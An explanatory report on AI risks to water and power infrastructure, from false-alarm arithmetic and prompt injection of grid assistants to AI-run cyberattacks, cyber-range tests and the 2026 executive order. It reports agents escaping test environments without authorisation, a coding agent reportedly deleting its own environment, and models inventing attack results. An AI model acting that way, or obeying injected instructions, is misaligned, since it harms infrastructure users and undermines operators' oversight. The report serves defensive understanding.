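A detector can be accurate overall and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a water company's detector makes 100,000 checks on its pumps each year, and one check in 1,000 involves a real fault. The detector catches 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks on healthy pumps:

- Real faults: 100, of which it catches 95 and misses 5
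- Checks on healthy pumps: 99,900, of which 999 cause a false alarm
- Total alarms: 95 + 999 = 1,094
- Proportion of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 1,094 = 8.7 per cent

The detector gets 99 per cent of checks right, but staff receive about three alarms a day, and more than nine in ten are false. After repeated false alarms, staff may be slow to respond to the next alarm.

The alarms are unreliable because faults are rare. If the supplier tested the same detector on equal numbers of healthy and faulty pumps, 99 per cent of its alarms would be right, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.01) = 0.99. A buyer who saw only that test would expect the alarms to be far more reliable than they are in use.

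Making the detector less sensitive might cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, but it would then catch only 70 per cent of faults. The company would get about 100 false alarms instead of 999 but miss 30 faults instead of 5. Requiring a second sensor to confirm every alarm could work better. If both sensors had the original error rates, about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain, with 10 faults missed. This assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which they would not be if both ran off one faulty power supply.

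Published accuracy figures often leave out information a buyer needs for this calculation. ExecutiveGov reports that C2E2, a project of the Department of Energy and Sandia, achieved 95 per cent accuracy in detecting and locating cyber threats. To work out how many of its alarms would be real, a utility would also need to know the false-alarm rate and how often attacks occur.

### Staff who can no longer take over

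Most plans for AI failure depend on a person stepping in. Suppose AI has set the chlorine dose at a treatment plant for three years. After a storm, the river water is too muddy for the program to handle, so the night operator has to set the dose by hand for the first time in years, in harder conditions than usual. Staff who rely on AI may also stop looking for problems it has missed.

Even skilled staff can receive more requests than they can answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights there. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for human confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited and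 added to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service.

The same confirmation system had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped cars would be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if a company manages each car separately.

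A control room could face the same problem. One engineer may be able to supervise AI at 20 pumping stations on a normal day, when one station an hour needs the engineer's help. During a regional power cut, all 20 could need help within a minute.

### Corrupted data and instructions

An attacker may find it easier to feed false data to a plant's AI than to break into the plant's controllers. False live readings take effect at once, but an engineer can discover them by checking a separate gauge. An intruder could instead add false readings to the records a utility uses to train its next model. This would take longer to work, but the error would stay in the model after the intruder had gone.

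Language models add another route for attack because they take in text from many places. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. *SoK* (2026), by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a related scenario on a power grid. A grid operator uses a supplier's AI assistant, which consults manuals, maintenance tickets and notes on the network's layout. An attacker alters one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and a tired engineer carries it out. This strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other programs reuse the same false information, which delays the repair.

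An assistant can also give such advice without an attack, because language models sometimes invent plausible answers. Andy Bochman, a grid strategist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Huffman that AI can recommend actions that human experts would know not to take. Experts are less likely to catch these recommendations if they are short of time or out of practice.

### Many operators relying on one model

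When many operators buy the same model, they share its faults. Suppose 20 utilities each use a different forecasting model, and each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. The chance that at least one utility has a failure is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent, but it is almost impossible for all 20 to fail together. If they all use the same model, the chance of any failure drops to 1 per cent, but a failure affects all 20 at once.

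The average number of failures is the same in both cases, 0.2 a year. But a utility that fails alone can borrow crews, equipment or electricity from its neighbours, which it cannot do if they have failed too. An attacker also gains more by corrupting a model that 20 utilities use. Thapa and colleagues therefore treat shared models as a way for one compromise to reach otherwise unconnected organisations.

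Sharing also has advantages. A large supplier can afford better testing and can fix a fault everywhere at once. Waymo, for example, began updating its whole fleet after the power cut.

Ordinary software already causes failures of this kind. In October 2025, a bug in automation software at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, caused a 15-hour outage that disrupted services including Snapchat and the payment service Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

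### The documented failures

Few failures of installed AI are publicly documented. The stalled robotaxis are the clearest example, and there appears to be no confirmed case of an operator's AI causing a major power cut or cutting off a city's water.

The cause of a 13-hour outage of an AWS service in December 2025 is disputed. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had decided to delete and recreate the computing environment it was working on. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026) gives the company's reply that an employee had set the access controls wrongly, that any tool could have caused the same problem, and that the outage affected only a service customers use to track their spending. Both accounts may be partly right, since an agent can make a bad decision and loose access controls can let it take effect.

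Many people suspected AI when several large systems failed within days of each other in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that neither Microsoft nor the FAA found evidence that AI was the cause. Microsoft blamed a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July. As some servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others and overloaded them, until more than 80 per cent had failed.

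The FAA traced the failure behind its nationwide ground stop to a new router in Arkansas. According to preliminary findings reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, a contractor's technician forced through the installation despite a faulty line, and the router flooded the network with signals.

Outages at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency followed. Some experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) said that so many failures in a week pointed to a shared cause, while Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI was exposing software flaws so quickly that organisations had to rush their repairs. But Rob Karas of CISA compared that week with the previous 52 and found only slightly more outages than usual, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026).

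The small number of known AI failures is weak evidence of safety. Few operators have yet given AI direct control, and a utility has little reason to publicise a bad forecast or a needless shutdown that its staff corrected.

### What the joint guidance asks of operators

CISA and its partners advise operators to ask first whether they need AI or whether an established method would work. An operator who goes ahead should test the system away from the live plant, keep an inventory of its AI, and include AI failures in its emergency plans. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, report signs that it can give bad advice, and let the operator switch it off. The agencies also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant.

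| Way of failing | Main advice | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions unlike the training data | Watch for drift, update the model, and return to non-AI control when performance falls below a set threshold | Each operator chooses the threshold |
| False alarms and missed faults | Learn the error rates and compare false alarms with how often real faults occur | No maximum error rate |
| Loss of skill | Train staff to work without AI and to check it against other sensors or their own senses | No required frequency for drills |
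| Corrupted data or instructions | Send data out of the plant without giving AI standing access back in; log what goes into and comes out of the AI | Little on checking the documents a language model consults |
| One model used by many operators | Ask suppliers how their products use AI and where they host the models | No method for finding models that many operators share |

The guidance is strongest on measures that one operator can take alone, such as sending data in only one direction. If a forecasting program receives copies of the plant's readings but has no connection back to the controllers, an attacker who takes over the program can still give staff bad advice but can't use the program to open a valve.

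Human approval is harder to apply because a person can't approve every adjustment by a program that steadies voltage in real time. Fixed limits in a separate, simpler controller can work at that speed. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice. They also call for safety thresholds and a fallback to manual or traditional automatic control.

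The largest gap in the guidance is that it does not give any agency the task of tracking which utilities depend on the same AI model. An operator can ask its supplier which model a product contains, but the answer won't show how many other utilities depend on that model. CISA is the obvious candidate to collect operators' answers because it coordinates across sectors.

All of the advice is voluntary and, like the 2024 DHS guidelines, contains few measurable requirements that an inspector could check. The agencies note that most international technical standards for AI suit office computers better than plant equipment, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that plants apply to other machinery.

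### Unapproved AI tools

An operator can follow the guidance only for AI that it knows about. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned about the AI tools that employees use without permission. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 managers and other senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Every organisation reported unapproved use except one, which had blocked such tools early. One manager estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of people used unapproved tools.

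Employees mostly wanted help with reports, research and code. Some uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory documents to public chatbots. At one organisation, software for monitoring leaks of sensitive data raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The managers described most of these incidents as minor and found no malicious intent, but an attacker who obtained the drawings could learn how a plant works.

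The managers had seen no unapproved AI agents, and the study found no major incident. They may have missed some unapproved AI use, because staff can use chatbots on their own phones. A chatbot's mistake can also affect machinery that the chatbot isn't connected to. At least one organisation's employees had used unapproved tools to write training materials, and a wrong step in a manual for restarting a pump could reach the control room.

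Banning the tools may only lead staff to hide their use. Several managers preferred to monitor use and provide an approved alternative, though some staff kept using the public tools. Suppliers also switch on AI features in software that the organisation approved before those features existed.

### Testing AI before it reaches the grid

Huffman reports that many suppliers of grid equipment acknowledged at a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory workshop that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. The Department of Energy funds research to fill this gap through AI-FORTS, a programme that began in 2024. The programme's page, *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, lists three aims: to defend energy systems against attackers who use AI, to use AI to defend those systems, and to protect the AI that operators have installed.

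The Department of Energy has opened two AI testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. At the first, Mjölnir, utilities and suppliers can upload a model and attack it to learn how easily it misbehaves or leaks data (Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). The second, Stormbreaker, opened in July 2026 and is for language models and agents. Testers can change one element at a time, such as the instructions or the available tools, or make a task steadily harder until the model fails (Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). An operator could use the harder tasks to learn when an assistant's advice becomes unreliable.

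STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems) comes closest to testing a whole plant. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories put AI into realistic copies of energy systems, simulate attacks on them, and run enough experiments to measure the damage and the uncertainty statistically. Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* lists it among four projects that AI-FORTS funds.

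Suppose a simulated grid normally loses power in 10 of 1,000 runs, but in 60 of 1,000 when an attacker corrupts the AI's data. The attack raises the chance of a power cut from 1 to 6 per cent. The 2024 sector assessments had no figures of this kind. But a laboratory can't measure how often attackers will try to corrupt the data, or how often they will succeed.

The team behind the voltage controller told Sandia Lab News that computer models do not fully capture the effects of delayed messages between software and real equipment, so they tested the controller with physical hardware before taking it to Texas. AI-FORTS offers utilities and suppliers similar help, but they do not have to accept it, and a grid operator can still install a product that no national laboratory has tested.

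## AI-enabled cyberattacks, late 2025 to December 2026

An attacker who finds a flaw in a utility's software is still several stages away from cutting off the water. In general terms, the attacker has to:

1. find a flaw and turn it into a working way in;
2. enter the office network and gain an administrator's powers;
3. cross from the office computers (IT) to the computers that control equipment (OT);
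4. learn what the equipment at that site does and what protects it;
5. send harmful commands before staff or safety devices can stop them.

AI has clearly sped up the first two stages. In laboratories and simulations, it has also completed the third stage, and at least one real attacker has used it to look for a way across. There is much less evidence about the last two stages, which depend on the details of the particular plant.

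In the following hypothetical example, AI speeds up crude disruption far more than carefully planned destruction. Suppose a team without AI needs 50 days to attack a plant: ten to find a flaw, five to take over the office network, five to reach the controllers and 30 to learn the plant well enough to do lasting damage. If AI makes everything except learning the plant ten times as fast, the first 20 days shrink to two and the total falls by about a third, to 32 days. An attacker who only wants to switch off whatever is within reach can skip most of the learning, so AI shortens that attack from about 20 days to about two.

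### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, for attempts to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded.

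Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. If hands-on work limits how many operations a team can run, automating that share would let the same people run five to ten times as many. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the attackers still had to check its work.

The group sought information, and Anthropic described no attempt to disrupt equipment. The company did not name the victims, so outsiders have little way to check its estimate.

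### Mythos and the British test networks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Some were decades old. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to technology suppliers so they could fix their products first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Mondaq reports that Anthropic widened access from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on 2 June, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier models.

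Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) warned in early May that defenders were losing their promised head start because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos within a month.

The comparison came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests advanced models before release. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack by itself. It has published results for three of them.

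| Range | What it simulates | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a company's network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A seven-step attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
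| Zero Energy | An attack on a well-protected company network | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. No model had finished it before Mythos.

Cooling Tower is the most relevant range for a utility. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that this did not show weakness against industrial equipment, because the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers. GPT-5.5 failed in the same part, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A month later, the newer version of Mythos completed the range.

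AISI appears not to have published a newer rate for Cooling Tower. The existing result shows that a model can complete such an attack in a simulation, but ten attempts are too few to establish how often. A model that succeeds in three of ten could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets in some respects. The model started with network access, nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

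AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete by itself, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by about 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all of them every time, so the test had become too easy to measure the best models.

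### A harder test in December 2026

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a test range that a model solved the first time the institute used it. The range imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. Its computers have automatic protection, its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker. Two OpenAI models found their own route by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

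The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, it took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 each, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

A real attack would be harder. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and the simulated network had no security team or real users. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no login details. However, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a skilled human partner could have improved them.

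Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He did not think the test proved that they could reliably beat any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

Open-weight models, whose use their developers can't restrict, are some months behind the leading models. In NIST's tests on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 still completed the range in one of ten attempts. No model had completed it before April. Haigh put the lag at four to six months and expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

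### The FBI and CISA warnings

Attackers used AI without waiting for the newest models. In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a program for authorised penetration testing, in which organisations let testers attack their systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX relies on other companies' AI models to carry out an intrusion with little human input. Security agencies call such programs agentic offensive frameworks. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October after criminals and spies had adopted it, but copies still circulate.

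On 13 November the FBI warned that some intrusions using ARTEX had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists energy, healthcare, telecommunications and finance among the sectors that attackers had targeted since August.

Privileged access means an administrator's powers over computers or accounts. An intruder who has it can usually copy records, lock files and create new accounts, but may still have no connection to a pump or a circuit breaker. The FBI mostly described thefts of data and access. In South Korea, for example, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

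Most of the known targets also appear to have escaped. Figures in *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* allow a rough calculation for two campaigns:

- A group that Microsoft considers aligned with China tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments through a backup service. The security company Huntress found at least 162 that it had compromised, or about 7 per cent.
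- A Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike, another security company, counted at least nine compromised, or about 4.5 per cent.

The true shares may be higher, because some victims may not have noticed. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who can try hundreds of targets at little cost.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a nearly autonomous intrusion in July 2026. The attackers' AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. CNA reports that in 2026 AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents had broken out of their test environments without human authorisation.

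CISA published a bulletin on ARTEX and four similar frameworks, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 1 December, the day after the FBI launched Countershift, a campaign to help organisations prepare. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving the frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. This is the clearest official confirmation that such tools have reached American infrastructure operators. CISA did not say how many incidents there were, and MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes no claim that an intruder disrupted a physical service.

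According to CISA, the frameworks use the same techniques as earlier attackers to exploit the same weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations. Familiar defences therefore still help, such as connecting fewer systems to the internet, fixing flaws quickly, strengthening logins and separating networks.

Fast attacks also leave staff little time to respond. An intrusion that begins at 2 a.m. and takes three hours is over before the day shift arrives at eight. Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems, pointed out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes his remedy, which is to remove every connection and feature that people do not need. The article also notes that the frameworks are noisy, so decoy systems have a good chance of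 exposing them.

### Attempts to reach control equipment

The best-documented attempt to use AI to get from office computers into a plant took place in Mexico. In January 2026 an attacker who had broken into several Mexican government organisations used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map their networks. The AI identified a management interface at a water utility as a possible route to the control equipment. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, reported the case in May and found no evidence that the attacker had reached the controls. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but did not invent a new way in.

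In August, the US government's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) warned that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common family of programmable logic controllers. They looked for poorly protected controllers that were reachable from the internet. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities.

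An attacker can reach a controller on the open internet without first crossing from IT to OT. The agencies judged that the attackers were exploring sites and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. The attackers had read data from controllers and written some to them, which could have been a test. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destruction.

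Laboratory tests by Booz Allen, a consulting firm, suggest what AI-enabled attacks could do next. The firm built an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. It gave frontier models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last test one of them took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models paused for human approval before any physical action, as the test rules required.

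One model found that a single gateway had live connections to 14 devices, including every controller it had identified. It also determined that it could send those controllers commands while showing operators false readings. An intruder who could do both might overflow the town's water tank unnoticed.

But the factory's own protections did interfere. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor.

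Frenos, a cybersecurity firm, tested attack planning separately from execution, using simulated water and power systems. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 36.2 per cent for the best foreign open-weight model. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out essential operational steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos also gave the models information about each site that a real attacker would have had to collect. Frenos and Booz Allen both sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results, though both reported where the models fell short.

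### How close the physical danger is

Attackers caused physical damage in 2026 without any confirmed help from AI. On the night of 11 October, intruders raised the temperature in refrigerators at about 700 French businesses, mostly supermarkets. The heat spoiled food worth up to tens of millions of euros and started at least 15 fires, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers also targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with what the French cybersecurity agency called "moderate effects". France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but Iran denied involvement.

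Other attackers took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days and caused pressure loss and flooding at water utilities in at least seven American states. In August a coordinated attack hit more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*.

These cases weaken the claim that physical disruption always takes deep knowledge of a site. Many shops use the same few makes of refrigeration controller, and high temperatures spoil food in any shop. Some of the French units ran outdated software. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* quotes Kevin Tellier, a French security engineer, as saying that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". An attacker who can do this by hand could use AI to find many more such devices.

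The argument for a near-term danger rests on this combination of cheap, fast AI and a lot of badly protected equipment. Attackers once had to concentrate on valuable targets because skilled people were scarce, which gave a small town's waterworks some protection. AI agents can examine the waterworks as thoroughly as they would a bank. If only one utility in 500 has a controller that an intruder can misuse, a gang that examines 5,000 utilities can expect to find ten.

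The engineering of each site still limits what the gang can do with them. To overflow the water tank, an intruder has to work out which number in the controller is the upper limit and how tall the tank is. Even then, a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the water gets too high would stop the attack, as long as the switch isn't connected to the controller. Large plants have many such devices, and engineers designed them to cope with mistakes and broken parts, so they also work against some deliberate attacks. To cause a long blackout, an intruder would have to defeat many different protections in the right order. None of the published tests comes close to showing that AI can do this at a real site.

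Separating networks also helps, but often less than the network's design suggests. In Booz Allen's laboratory, firewalls and divisions between zones slowed the models but didn't stop them. Thapa and colleagues argue that operators have long relied on separated networks and on people having time to respond, and that frontier AI undermines both. They recommend measuring the time between detecting an intrusion and containing it. Delaying an intruder by 30 minutes doesn't help if staff need an hour to get permission to disconnect the plant.

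Manual operation is the last protection, and it has worked. When a later attack warmed refrigerators holding French blood supplies, employees noticed quickly and moved some of the blood to other units. In earlier attacks by pro-Russian groups, operators continued operating manually, according to ExecutiveGov.

It works less well when many sites fail at once. Suppose 30 small towns rely on one contractor with three crews, and a crew needs four hours to restore each town's controls. The last towns will wait 40 hours (30 × 4 ÷ 3). If a full tank lasts six hours, most of the towns will run dry unless their own staff can work the pumps by hand.

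On current evidence, small operators with common equipment exposed to the internet face the most immediate danger, because harming them takes little engineering knowledge and they have the fewest people to respond. A well-run power grid is a much harder target, but Haigh's advice to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date applies to its owners too.

### Deciding whether AI was responsible

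Officials have sometimes blamed AI before anyone published proof. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 12 November that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the French attacks. He offered no evidence, as even Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) acknowledges. French investigators based their case against Iran on the attackers' infrastructure, similarities to earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi. None of this evidence shows whether the attackers used AI. A script written by a model can look much like one written by a person, and an attack simple enough for a teenager to carry out did not require AI.

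The outages that began on 12 November posed the same problem on a larger scale. *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that flights stopped for four and a half hours, the longest stoppage in the United States since September 2001. EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026) gives the Federal Aviation Administration's figure of about 12,462 cancelled flights. More failures followed on the next two working days.

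| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Known link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A software defect | None |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Faulty installation of network equipment | None |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An unspecified technology failure | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | None |
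| 17 November | National Security Agency | Routine maintenance | Patches for a flaw that someone had found with AI |

"AI caused the outages" could mean that attackers used AI, that AI wrote faulty repairs, or that AI found so many flaws that organisations rushed their repairs. Each of these causes would leave different evidence.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said officials saw no signs of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, and the affected companies did not report one. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin put his confidence at 98 per cent.

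Mullin nevertheless suggested that AI had probably caused the failures by rewriting code in systems too old to keep up. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* reports that he was repeating what an unnamed person in the technology industry had told him. No company has shown that AI wrote the change that failed, which would be needed to support this explanation.

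Rushed repairs are the most plausible link between AI and the outages. Clayton attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patches for a PHP flaw that someone had found with AI the month before. PHP is a widely used programming language. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was "fairly confident" that the push to fix newly revealed flaws explained most of the outages, according to WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. Vasant Dhar of New York University objected that nobody had fully explained anything. Only one of the six stated causes has a publicly known connection to a flaw found with AI, which supports Dhar's caution.

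T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company and suspected a shared cause, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable". How improbable it is depends on how often large outages normally happen. If they are independent and the country averages one a week, the chance of six or more in a particular week is about 0.06 per cent, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 3 per cent. If the average is two a week, the chance for the year rises to about 58 per cent. Journalists also pay more attention to smaller failures after a big one, which makes a cluster look denser.

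CISA compared outages with those in the previous 52 weeks and found only a slight rise. Rob Karas called them "roughly the same" across the internet, MeriTalk reported. A broad wave of AI attacks, or of failed repairs, should have raised the total more than that, so the comparison is evidence against a single large cause. It doesn't show what happened at any one organisation, and it counts every outage equally, so a failed website and a nationwide halt to flights could each add one to the total.

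Clients of the insurance firm Marsh, however, reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. This fits the warnings about faster attacks, but four weeks of data is a small sample, and clients may have become more willing to report incidents. The figures also do not show how many incidents involved AI.

Better attribution would require operators to share their logs and repair records. On 12 November, the day Microsoft's services failed, members of President Trump's AI task force met to discuss how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks without facing legal consequences.

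## The federal response of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Trump repeated his objection to "overly burdensome regulation" but accepted that advanced AI raised security problems that departments had to tackle together. He gave them 30 or 60 days for most of the work. Nearly all of the work either concerns the government's own computers or depends on companies agreeing to cooperate.

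### The test for a covered frontier model

President Biden used the amount of computing power needed to train an AI model to decide whether the government should be told about it. Trump's order relies instead on tests of what a model can do. Section 3 tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA, part of the Department of Defense, gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect military networks. Its director decides whether a model passes the threshold. The director must consult several other officials, including the head of CISA, but does not need their consent.

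A test of ability can catch a small but dangerous model that a limit on computing power would miss, but it is harder for companies to plan for. A developer could work out in advance whether a training run would exceed Biden's limit of 10^26 operations, but it can't know whether its next model will pass a secret test. It has to ask the government, which may share its assessments "as appropriate". Secrecy probably makes the test harder to cheat, since developers can't train a model to do badly on questions they haven't seen.

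Results can also go out of date quickly. If the benchmark contained 20 simulated attacks and the threshold were 12, a model that completed 11 would not be covered, but an updated version might complete 14 a month later. Mythos improved about that quickly in Britain's simulated industrial attack, which only its second version could complete. Trump told the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark but set no rule for when to retest a model.

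### Thirty days, and then the trusted partners

Under the same section, the agencies must design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. Early access is meant to let those partners strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

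The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a bank and a maker of pump controllers on 1 October. Officials could start testing it on 1 September. From October, the controller maker could use the model to find flaws in its own products and fix them before attackers had the same tool. The time it had to do this would depend on the developer, because the order sets no minimum gap between early access and public release.

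A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the final period could be too short to find every risk, and that the framework will have gaps if major developers stay out or if the agencies define covered models narrowly.

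Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory system of licences, permits or approval before release. This stops officials from using that part of the order as the basis for a licence, which is narrower than the ban on licensing that lawyers have described. It does not prevent Congress from creating a licence or cancel powers that departments already have under other laws.

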